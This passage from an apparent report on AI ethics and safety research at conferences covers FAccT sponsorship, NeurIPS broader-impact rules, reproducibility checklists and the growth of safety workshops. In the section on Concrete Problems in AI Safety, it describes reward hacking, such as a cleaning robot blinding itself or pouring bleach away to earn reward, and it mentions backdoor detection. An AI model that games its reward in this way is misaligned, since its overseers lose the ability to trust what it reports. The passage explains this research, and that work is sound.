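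The conference suspended Google as a sponsor (Times Higher Education, *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit*, 2021). Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, said the executive committee wanted to review its sponsorship policy first. He told Inside Higher Ed that the suspension had no other effect and that Google's researchers could still attend and present their work.

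Some members wanted the conference to go much further. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued that technology companies use FAccT to advertise their commitment to ethics. They compared this to tobacco companies funding health research, and cited reviews of drug trials which found that company funding is associated with results that favour the company. Their main example was a 2021 FAccT paper that audited a program for screening job applicants. Pymetrics, which made the program, had paid the university team and agreed with it on a fixed list of criteria to check. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics.

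Pymetrics let the researchers read its source code, which gave their audit an advantage over *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru needed nobody's permission for that study but could observe only the outputs. However, a company that chooses an audit's questions can avoid the ones it expects to fail. Young and colleagues therefore wanted FAccT to manage conflicts of interest with stricter measures than disclosure alone. They also asked it to make room for activists who can speak directly about harm, and to encourage open disagreement instead of consensus.

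In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) surveyed 60 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers. Concern about company influence was also a major theme of the answers.

Without sponsors, FAccT would have had to raise its fees or cut its grants for students and people from poorer countries, which is why it did not simply refuse their money. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), a report for the executive committee, put the cost of the 2022 conference at $786,500. Registration fees brought in $187,000 and sponsors gave $365,000, 71% of it from companies.

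Barocas and Hildebrandt listed six risks of company sponsorship, including that sponsors could distort the choice of research questions and gain undeserved legitimacy and the power to make demands. But they also gave reasons to accept the money. Sponsorship, they argued, works like a tax on the firms that contribute most to the problems under study. Foundation money is less pure than it seems, since many foundations hold fortunes made in industry and invest in the same companies. A conference that relied on foundations would also compete for grants with civil society groups, which can't turn to companies instead.

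A vote on the 2022 sponsors shows how difficult it is to decide which companies to accept. FAccT's steering committee rejected Google and Meta, yet the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee would reject only companies in the middle of a public controversy, even if other companies were very similar. They doubted that more detailed criteria would help.

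FAccT chose limits and disclosure instead of a ban. For the 2023 conference, it required accepted papers to state who had funded the work and what part each funder played, from the design of the study to the approval of the text. Under by-laws that FAccT (2023) adopted that October, organisers should aim to have no sponsor give more than 20% of total sponsorship. In 2022, four sponsors had each given slightly more than that. The by-laws also require the conference to publish the amounts, and they bar a company employee from joining the executive committee while another company employee is a member. These rules make influence easier to see, but they don't remove the dependence that Young and colleagues objected to, since a conference could meet the 20% target with five companies as its only sponsors.

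### FAccT in 2025 and 2026

FAccT (2025) reported a record 812 submissions for the conference in Athens, 12% more than the year before. It accepted 218 of them, or 26.8%, which is close to the acceptance rate at NeurIPS. Almost 700 reviewers took part, and at least one programme chair looked closely at each of the 150 papers on which reviewers had no clear consensus.

Mixing disciplines makes reviewing harder. The organisers had to write guides to the process, because this style of reviewing is common in computer science but unusual elsewhere. Reviewers also raised ethical concerns about 45 papers, mostly because a study of human subjects did not mention approval by an ethics committee. The rules on such approval differ between fields and countries. Authors chose from six subject areas, which were used to match papers with reviewers, but more than half of the papers came under "evaluations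 and evaluation practices", so that label was little help in matching.

FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 includes a study of Uber's pay over several years, research on people under compulsory immigration surveillance in the United States, and a review of the bias audits that a New York City law requires for hiring software. It also includes more technical papers, such as one on how data representation affects SHAP's explanations.

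The call for papers for the ninth FAccT conference, in Montréal in June 2026, invited work from all fields on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". The organisers added a stage in which authors could revise a paper before the final decision, which brought the process closer to journal reviewing. FAccT (2025) also required every author to state whether and how they had used generative AI to prepare the manuscript, and prohibited using it to write text wholesale. Participants are still debating how to run the conference. *'Taking Stock at FAccT'* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes a consultation in which participants wrote and voted on statements about its future, which went into a report for its leaders.

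### Whether separate venues drew the work away

FAccT and AIES have grown, though not every year. The numbers below come from Silva and Oduro's collection, which leaves out papers published only as abstracts.

| Conference | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 70 | 74 | 174 | 144 | 167 | 206 |
| AIES | 68 | 109 | 105 | 97 | 150 | 238 |

Of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed, the share that appeared at the ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. This suggests that these conferences did not draw ethics research away from the general ones. Over the whole period, 65.8% of the confirmed papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences.

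The decline is partly because the ethics venues grew a little more slowly than the others. But ethics also took up more of the general programme. Combining the percentages with the sizes of the conferences suggests that ethics papers rose from roughly 3% of the machine learning and language papers in the first three years to between 4% and 5% in the last three, with 4.2% in 2025. The collection begins two years after FAccT did, so it can't show whether some work moved to FAccT when it began.

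The venues' 4,226 ethics papers are spread unevenly across subjects. Privacy accounts for 949 and the fair allocation of things such as loans or jobs for 883. Researchers can often write an algorithm for either problem and test it on a benchmark. Only 178 papers are about auditing and 93 about documentation and transparency, the subject of *Model Cards*.

Research on race is much more concentrated. Of the 254 papers with race as a main or substantial topic, 139 appeared at the ethics venues, 85 at the language conferences and 30 at the four machine learning conferences. The true numbers are probably higher, because Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts and did not check papers they had classified as reliability research or general machine learning.

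Supporters of separate venues can argue that these 139 papers might never have appeared at a leading conference otherwise. A machine learning reviewer knows how to judge a new training method but may not know whether interviews with 20 benefit claimants are enough, or whether an argument about discrimination law is original. FAccT can send such papers to reviewers who do know. A doctoral student in law or sociology also gains a publication that computer scientists respect.

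The opposing argument is that a separate venue gives the general conferences an excuse to turn fairness papers away. An area chair at ICML can reject a study of a hiring program and advise sending it to FAccT, and the engineers who build such programs may never hear of it. Separate venues could then reinforce the division between safety and ethics researchers, who seldom write papers together. Rejected papers would be the best evidence for either side, but Silva and Oduro's collection contains only accepted ones.

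Most ethics papers appear at the general conferences, and their share there has grown, so separate venues have not let those conferences ignore ethics as a whole. The argument that they have is more plausible for work that depends on evidence about particular people. From 2020 to 2025, 30 of the nearly 53,000 papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were on race.

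## NeurIPS asks authors about harms

FAccT and AIES attract researchers who have already chosen to study the social effects of AI. In 2020 NeurIPS made other researchers consider these effects too, by requiring every submitted paper to discuss how the research might affect society, for good or bad. The rule applied to papers on faster matrix multiplication as well as papers on face recognition.

### The 2020 rule

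NeurIPS announced the rule early in the year and set a paper deadline of 5 June. The rule resembled a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who wanted peer review to cover the negative effects of computing research as well as its benefits.

Authors had to add a section on the "broader impact" of their work, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. The section didn't count towards the eight-page limit. Authors with very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply.

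The review form described in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had two questions on the subject. Reviewers first said whether the broader impact section was adequate ("yes", "no" or "only partially"). They then said whether the paper raised ethical concerns, for example because its data reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to cause injury. They had to score the paper independently of this answer. If the area chair shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning could also review the paper.

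Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, chaired this ethics review, which NeurIPS (2021) later described as a pilot. It had a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, according to the programme chairs' account quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). They saw only the 13 papers that technical reviewers had both flagged and rated highly on technical grounds. NeurIPS rejected four of these for ethical reasons, after a discussion that included the technical reviewers and the programme chairs. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS accepted seven others on condition that the authors revised the broader impact section or removed problematic data sets.

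NeurIPS received more than 9,400 submissions that year, so it rejected about one in 2,350 on ethical grounds. More papers than that probably had ethical problems, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers.

NeurIPS also gave authors mixed messages about the risk of rejection. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but its call for papers said that it might reject papers for ethical reasons. These policies were compatible, since a paper could be rejected for what the researchers had done rather than how they described it. But an author who noticed a possible misuse could reasonably fear that mentioning it would draw reviewers' attention to it.

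### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest was "Not applicable".

Ashurst and colleagues estimated how many authors had opted out by reading the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer themselves and treating every longer one as a real attempt. They classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opt-outs. These included 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, so a different reading could put the rate anywhere from 7% to 11%. The rate varied between subject areas by much more than this.

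| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's co-authors had worked mainly on these questions. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. The rule gave OpenAI a place to publish this analysis, though the company might have published it anyway.

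Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that the average statement contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", and 1.3 for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of the listed words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading the statements in random order and sorting passages by theme. They stopped after about 300, when new statements added little. Some authors left out harms or said there were none. Others described benefits at length and ended with one sentence of warning, for instance that an army could use the method. The table shows how many of the 300 statements mentioned each of six kinds of consequence, with examples.

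| Consequence | Statements | A benefit | A harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | Cheaper parcel delivery by drone | Loss of privacy as methods become cheaper to use |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | Correcting bias in a data set | Genetic risk scores that are less accurate for people without European ancestry |
| Privacy | 58 | Keeping personal data on the user's own device | Identifying people from their activity |
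| Environment | 30 | Better climate models | Energy used in training |
| Work | 19 | Higher productivity | Automated calls that replace community health workers |
| Media | 18 | Detecting fake news | Producing fake images |

Authors also mentioned robustness and reliability in 64 statements, a method's ability to work on new problems in 46, accuracy in 38 and interpretability in 31. They usually presented these qualities as benefits, often without saying who would gain. In almost two thirds of the statements, authors identified who the work might affect, but many named only a field such as healthcare.

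Authors had little reason to do more. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers and found that most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Many saw the task as a burden, although some of those who supported the rule valued the thinking it required. Employers may also have discouraged authors from being frank. About a third of the papers had authors from both companies and universities, and Prunkl and colleagues expect companies to play down risks that threaten their business.

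### From statement to checklist

The separate statement was compulsory for only one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, programme chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs combined the subject with an existing checklist on reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat an experiment and reach the same conclusion. They also took ideas from model cards and tested the new list on volunteers.

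The checklist comes at the end of the paper, and authors answer its questions with "yes", "no" or "n/a". One question is whether they discussed any potential negative effects on society. There is no question about benefits, which authors already described willingly. A "no" is acceptable if the author can justify it. For example, NeurIPS accepts that error bars may take too much computing. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021) confirmed that a "no" was typically not a reason for rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms.

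After the change, any discussion of harms had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss effects on society, but as Ashurst and colleagues note, authors could use it for another experiment instead. Discussions of harms could also appear anywhere in the paper, which made them much harder for researchers to collect and compare.

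Ethics review continued alongside the checklist and grew. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds. The next year NeurIPS (2022) invited 328 people to be ethics reviewers and said their reviews were meant to inform authors, not punish them. Reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, according to NeurIPS (2023), but the share of submissions flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. These figures can't be compared with the 13 papers of 2020, because those had already passed technical review.

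The 2026 NeurIPS handbook still requires the checklist but not a separate section on broader impacts. The main addition since 2021 is a code of ethics, first drafted in 2022 and adopted for the 2023 conference. Researchers must pay study participants at least the local minimum wage and should ask for consent before building a data set from real people's data. They should also consider whether someone could use their work to injure, surveil or discriminate against people. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

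Reviewers can now give the two highest scores only to papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. If a paper fails to discuss how others might misuse its method, the handbook lets the area chair ask for a revision, or reject the paper and suggest another conference. As written, this is stricter than the 2020 rule, under which an inadequate statement could not by itself lead to rejection. Ethics reviewers still only advise, and the programme chairs decide on rejection in extreme cases.

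### The case for such rules and the objections

Prunkl and colleagues base much of their case for impact statements on what researchers know about their work before others use it. A researcher who has written a program for removing noise from images, for example, knows where it fails long before a hospital builds it into a scanner. Regulators usually learn about a technology after it is in use, so an early warning would give them more time. A collection of statements can also show which risks researchers agree on, and researchers who regularly think about harm may choose different projects later.

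Critics reply that a compulsory paragraph turns ethics into box-ticking. Research funders have had the same problem. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body, dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout the proposal. Ashurst and colleagues answer that 75% of theory authors wrote something in 2020 even though they were allowed not to, and that one year with little guidance is a poor test. Prunkl and colleagues suggest prizes for good statements and closer attention from reviewers. Those measures might improve the writing, but well-written statements can still be a formality.

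Many effects of basic research are also impossible to foresee. A faster training method could help to detect tumours or to track dissidents, and its inventor has no special insight into which will happen. The critic Eytan Adar has questioned whether such statements would amount to more than "speculative fiction". But authors already speculate about benefits in their introductions, and few reviewers complain. They can also keep to what they know instead of predicting distant uses. The statement on genetic risk scores, for instance, described a limitation of existing data and the people it would affect.

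The lack of training is a more serious problem. Prunkl and colleagues compare the rule to asking a philosopher whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. They also describe a British experiment in which Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, none mentioned future effects on society, and some said they felt unqualified. The applicants who did consider wider effects had brought in specialists from other fields, which suggests that training matters less than access to someone who has it, although a small university may have no such person. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 16% of respondents had looked for outside help with their NeurIPS statement.

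Reviewers share the work too. The chairs of the language conference NAACL ran a similar process and called ethics review highly valuable but "very difficult to execute well". In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they argue that a programme committee is the wrong group to check ethical standards and that most of the work should happen before submission. Reviewers may also disagree with one another. Studies of hospital and university ethics boards, which have far more experience, have found large differences in how boards judge the same risks.

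NeurIPS has reduced the burden by sending only flagged papers to ethics reviewers, so more than 95% of submissions never reach them. The code of ethics should make decisions more consistent, because reviewers now work from a published list of concerns. Neither measure solves the timing problem, because researchers have already collected the data and finished the experiments by the time a paper reaches any reviewer.

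### Rules on code and data

Nobody can say how much more authors thought about harms after 2020, because there are no comparable statements from earlier years. Sharing code and data is easier to measure, and the conferences have made rules about that too. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a code submission policy in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI added checklists in 2021, and ICML did in 2023. Since 2022, ICLR has instead invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement.

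Coakley and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers from these five conferences, published between 2014 and 2024. They left out theoretical papers, about 8% of the total, and recorded which of seven items each of the others contained, such as a link to the code or a description of the hardware. They had developed the models' instructions on 400 papers that people had already labelled, and later checked another 160 by hand.

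The share of papers with a link to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share using public data rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%.

Coakley and colleagues tested whether the checklists had caused the change by fitting one trend line to the years before each conference's rule and another to the years after. If a checklist worked, the item should have spread faster afterwards. The rate increased in 15 of the 35 comparisons (seven items at five conferences). If the rules had no effect, about half would have increased by chance, and 15 or more would have done so 84% of the time. The test therefore provides no evidence that the checklists sped up the change.

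At NeurIPS alone the results are more mixed. The table gives the yearly change in the percentage of papers containing each item.

| Item | Points per year, 2014–2018 | Points per year, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Public data | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| How the data were split for training and testing | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Algorithm written out in steps | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hardware | 0.8 | 11.7 |
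| Software and versions | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Settings of the experiment | −0.8 | 3.1 |

Five of the seven rates increased, compared with ten of 28 at the other four conferences. Chance alone would produce five or more increases out of seven about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the NeurIPS checklist had a general effect. The increase for hardware is harder to attribute to chance because it is so large. Hardware is also the easiest item to report, since an author can name a chip in one sentence, whereas preparing code for strangers to use can take weeks.

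The test has weaknesses that could hide a real effect. It records only whether a rate went up or down, so the jump for hardware counts no more than a tiny change. Once nine papers in ten used public data, that share could hardly keep rising at the old rate. ICML had only two years of papers after its rule, too few for a reliable trend. Habits may also have spread between conferences, because authors often resubmit papers rejected by NeurIPS to ICML or ICLR. Still, code sharing at NeurIPS was already rising by five points a year before the first checklist, and it continued to rise at almost exactly the same rate afterwards.

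Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose conclusions other researchers could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They did not repeat any experiments themselves. They relied on an earlier study that had succeeded with six of seven papers that shared code and data (86%), and with five of 15 that shared only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only public data, which gives

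0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%.

The 86% comes from only seven papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. A link to code also doesn't guarantee that the code works. In an earlier study, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting tried the code from 601 computer science papers and could run only 48% of it. The rise in reproducibility is therefore a rough estimate, though the rise in sharing is well established.

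### Changes to papers and changes to research

Shared code lets other researchers do more with a paper, such as re-test its methods. Athalye and colleagues had complete code for fewer than half of the defences they re-tested in 2018, while researchers running a similar re-test today would probably start with code for most of them. The conferences' checklists may have helped to make sharing normal, but the evidence suggests that this was mostly due to a movement that had begun earlier. The clearest effect of a checklist has been on the text of papers, which include more information about hardware.

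The broader impact statement also mainly changed the text of papers. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors usually described the consequences of work they had already finished. This was partly unavoidable in 2020, since many projects were well advanced when NeurIPS announced the rule. Writing the statement could have influenced authors' later work, and Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest testing this by interviewing authors or comparing their later papers with their earlier statements. The statements cannot have directly inflated the language models' counts of safety and ethics papers, because those models were given only titles and abstracts.

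Ethics review has had a more direct effect, but on very few papers. It kept four papers out of NeurIPS 2020, and some authors had to remove data sets from their work. It may also discourage researchers from submitting work that breaks the code of ethics, but the figures would not show this.

A review before the research begins could influence the choice of data and methods while they are still easy to change. At Stanford, Michael Bernstein and colleagues have set up such a review for research grants, which requires applicants to discuss possible harms to society, and how they would reduce them, before they receive the money. A conference first sees the work when the paper is submitted, so it has no comparable power over the project.

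## Safety research moves from workshops to the main track

Safety research could grow at conferences only if researchers had safety problems worth working on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five that a machine learning researcher could start on immediately. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah announced the paper on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) and wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

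### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Much of that discussion concerned machines far more intelligent than people. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could study accidents without assuming that such machines would exist. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Most of their examples involved reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

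| Problem | What the robot might do | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room | Have a program move a block past simulated vases, in a new layout each time, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if its reward depends on seeing no mess | Let a program distort its own view of a simulated world, and check whether it still pursues the real goal |
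| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every decision | Show a program its reward in only 10% of its attempts, and see whether it learns almost as fast |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build a set of simulated worlds with disasters that a careful program could predict |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, having never met a pet in training | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and test whether it knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

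Preventing side effects is harder than it looks. A designer might subtract a penalty from an office robot's reward for *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the office and its state at the start. But the robot would then resist every change, including those made by people, and might put back each chair that a worker moved. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had stood still. This fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, since suddenly stopping could do damage. The result also depends on how the program describes the room. A spinning fan is always changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it says only that the fan is on.

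Reward hacking often starts with a measure that worked well until someone rewarded it. A cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach use looks like a good measure of cleaning. If the designer rewards bleach use, the robot can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several rewards, which are harder to cheat all at once. They also suggested trip wires, loopholes that designers deliberately leave open and monitor so they can stop a program that uses one.

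For distributional shift, statisticians already had a partial solution. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 2% of words wrong in clean recordings and 30% in noisy ones. If 90% of its training recordings are clean, its average error on recordings like these is 4.8%. If half of the users' recordings are noisy, the error in use will be 16%. A developer without transcripts of the users' recordings can still estimate this by giving each test recording the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), which compares how common such recordings are in use and in training. The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for noisy recordings and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for clean ones, so the estimate is

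0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% ≈ 16%.

Importance weighting assumes that a recording has the same correct transcript in both settings. Amodei and colleagues called this kind of assumption very strong and untestable. The method also fails if the training data contain no noisy recordings, because calculating the weight would then require dividing by zero.

Researchers had already written a good deal about two of the five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, but little about side effects and reward hacking. *Concrete Problems* therefore both proposed new research and brought existing research under the name of safety. A later rise in "safety" papers could come from new work or from existing lines of work being relabeled.

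### The workshops of 2016 and 2017

On 5 April, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the six authors, invited submissions to a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" (Steinhardt 2016, *CfP*). It took place at ICML in New York on 23 June, the day after Olah's announcement. The call for papers came out before *Concrete Problems*, so the paper can't have inspired the workshop, though some of the same people were behind both.

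A second edition followed at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December. NeurIPS's event description, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, gives self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples and includes the question of how people can monitor systems that work on too large a scale for constant supervision. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge co-sponsored the workshop and counted 29 papers. ICML hosted another edition in 2017.

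At NIPS on 9 December 2017, some of the same organisers held a workshop with a more ambitious title, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues asked for papers on learning what people want, building reliable systems, and coping with users who make mistakes or give incomplete instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a participant's report, calls it a more long-term version of the earlier workshops. The institute, a non-profit that wants more research of this kind, was offering grants for it.

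Two of the workshop's talks connected separate fields. Ian Goodfellow argued that adversarial examples matter for alignment too. A program that learns its reward from data may find inputs that the learned measure wrongly scores highly, just as an attacker finds images that a classifier mislabels. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a reward with a contract. Neither reward designers nor contract writers can foresee every situation, but people fill the gaps in contracts with shared common sense, which a robot may lack.

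The main track had accepted work on these problems by then. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, appeared at NIPS 2017. The method treats a reward as evidence only of what the designer wanted in the place where the robot was trained. If that place had no lava and the reward doesn't mention it, lava could be good, bad or harmless, so a cautious robot avoids it. In its report, the Future of Life Institute described the results as encouraging but noted that such a robot might avoid anything new, including gold.

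Another paper at the same conference dealt with scalable oversight. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, and their co-authors showed a person two short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was closer to the goal. The program learned a reward from these choices, and that reward was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. Safety papers thus reached the main track while the first workshops were still running, so in these cases the subject did not have to pass through workshops first.

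Researchers also began to build the tests that *Concrete Problems* had called for. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. In one task, a program has to reach a goal without making changes to its surroundings that it cannot undo. Such tests let researchers measure success, although a program that avoids damage in a small simulation may still cause it in a real office.

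### Safety workshops from 2019 to 2022

By 2019 AAAI, ICLR and IJCAI had safety workshops too. SafeAI met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January. Its call for papers, *SafeAI 2019* on EasyChair, lists four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems*, along with certification, legal liability and industrial experience. The organisers included people from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the French research institute CEA LIST, so the workshop also reached engineers with little interest in hypothetical future AI.

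CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports that participants presented 22 papers. The best paper prize went to a method for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network during training. The event was small because AAAI generally limited its workshops to 25 to 65 participants.

The ICLR workshop, SafeML, took place in New Orleans on 6 May and published no formal proceedings. According to EasyChair, authors could submit the same paper elsewhere at the same time, so they could get comments on unfinished work and still send it to a main track. The IJCAI workshop, AISafety, met in Macao on 11 and 12 August and did publish proceedings. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) groups the papers into sessions on safe learning, reinforcement learning, autonomous vehicles, and value alignment with ethics and bias.

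NeurIPS hosted the ML Safety Workshop in December 2022. One of its organisers, Dan Hendrycks, had recently written a research agenda with Steinhardt and others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this agenda defined safety more broadly than *Concrete Problems* had and added questions about monitoring and systemic effects. Researchers could now also present work on detecting hidden behaviour in a network as safety research.

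### Subject areas, special tracks and separate venues

A main-track paper has to satisfy whichever reviewers it gets. Suppose 2% of a conference's reviewers know the research on reward hacking. If the organisers assigned four reviewers to each paper at random, about 92% (0.98⁴) of the papers on reward hacking would have no reviewer who knew the subject. Reviewers unfamiliar with it might reject a good paper because they don't see why the problem matters, or accept a weak one because they don't know that someone has already solved that problem.

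Subject areas reduce the risk that a paper goes to reviewers who don't know its field. Authors choose an area when they submit, and reviewers state which areas they know. The organisers' software uses this information to match papers with reviewers, usually together with the reviewers' preferences and the text of their own papers. An area chair who knows the subject can also recognise when a reviewer has misunderstood a paper. The method works only if the areas are narrow enough, as FAccT found in 2025 when more than half of its papers fell under one label.

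In 2018, ICLR's list of subject areas consisted mostly of kinds of representation learning and their applications. The list now includes an area for interpretability and explainable AI, and another that combines alignment, fairness, safety and privacy. ICML also lists safety as an area. NeurIPS has changed less, and its 2026 call still has no separate line for interpretability, robustness or safety.

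Yet frontier safety has made up a similar share of papers at all three conferences. A named area therefore can't explain much of the growth, though the form where NeurIPS authors choose their areas may be more detailed than the call for papers. A new area may also be as much a result of growth as a cause, since organisers have little reason to create one until they receive enough papers to fill it.

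AAAI set up special tracks on safe and robust AI in 2023 and on alignment in 2025. A special track has its own call for papers and reviewing instructions, but its papers appear in the conference's proceedings. Authors therefore get the status of a leading conference and reviewers who expect their subject. In the Stanford AI Index, however, the share of responsible AI papers at AAAI fell sharply in 2025, the year of the alignment track, although the keyword search may have missed some of the track's papers.

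Safety researchers also founded their own conferences. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023 and covered research on attacks, privacy and fairness. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, shortly before an international government summit on AI in the same city. The number of frontier safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS doubled in 2025, so separate venues have not so far led the general conferences to neglect the subject, a worry critics could also have about FAccT.

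### The workshops at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has accepted 102 workshops for December 2026, spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Four have interpretation or interpretability in their titles:

- Interpreting Agent Behavior
- XAI4Science, on interpretable models for scientific discovery
- Interpretability as a Science
- Interpretability for Discovery

Another four name safety or security:

- Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond
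- Foundations of Language Model Security
- Secure and Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning
- Child Safety in AI

These eight make up 7.8% of the programme. Another 13 titles refer to alignment, trust, robustness, reliability or privacy, which would bring the total to 21, or about a fifth. But the wider count includes workshops on simulating clinical trials and on long-term memory for personal assistants, and even the narrower count includes work outside frontier safety, such as the workshop on quantum machine learning. Counting by title can also miss relevant work, such as a workshop on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, which could easily count as interpretability.

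The 7.8% is close to the 8.3% share of frontier safety papers at ICLR and ICML this year, but the two figures measure different things. The organisers say they tried to balance research areas when choosing workshops, so the programme reflects their choices as well as the number of proposals.

A small comparison suggests that safety research depends less on workshops than it once did. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* lists fifteen workshops, at least three of them on safety, secure machine learning or the interpretability of networks. This year's NeurIPS programme has far more workshops on AI agents, a newer subject. The numbers are small and the conferences differ, but a subject with many main-track papers has less need for workshops.

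### Whether the workshops caused the growth

CSER claims that regular workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". It helped to fund one workshop and organise another, so it isn't neutral, but the claim is plausible. Workshops let students find collaborators and learn which experiments others would accept as evidence, and organisers learn who could review such papers. Steinhardt helped to organise the 2016 workshops and the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, so the small early meetings had at least some continuity with the later field.

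The timing suggests that workshops alone did not cause the growth in frontier safety papers. In 2019, after three years of workshops, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together published only nine such papers, and the steep rise came after 2023. The narrow definition of frontier safety accounts for some of the delay, but the arrival of highly capable systems could also explain the growth.

A broader definition gives an earlier starting date. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases and followed references from 11 influential papers. They narrowed almost 2,800 results to 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found increasing growth from 2016. *Concrete Problems* and the first of these workshops appeared that year, but they assume that the spread of deep learning was partly responsible. Their largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers,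 which statisticians studied long before such work was called AI safety. Their search ended in November 2023, so it covers little of the steepest part of the rise.

Robustness researchers could persuade reviewers without a safety workshop by reporting a benchmark score. Side effects and reward hacking had no equally familiar test. This suggests that *Concrete Problems* was right to propose experiments as well as problems, and that a subject's chances in the main track depend heavily on whether reviewers know how to judge a result.

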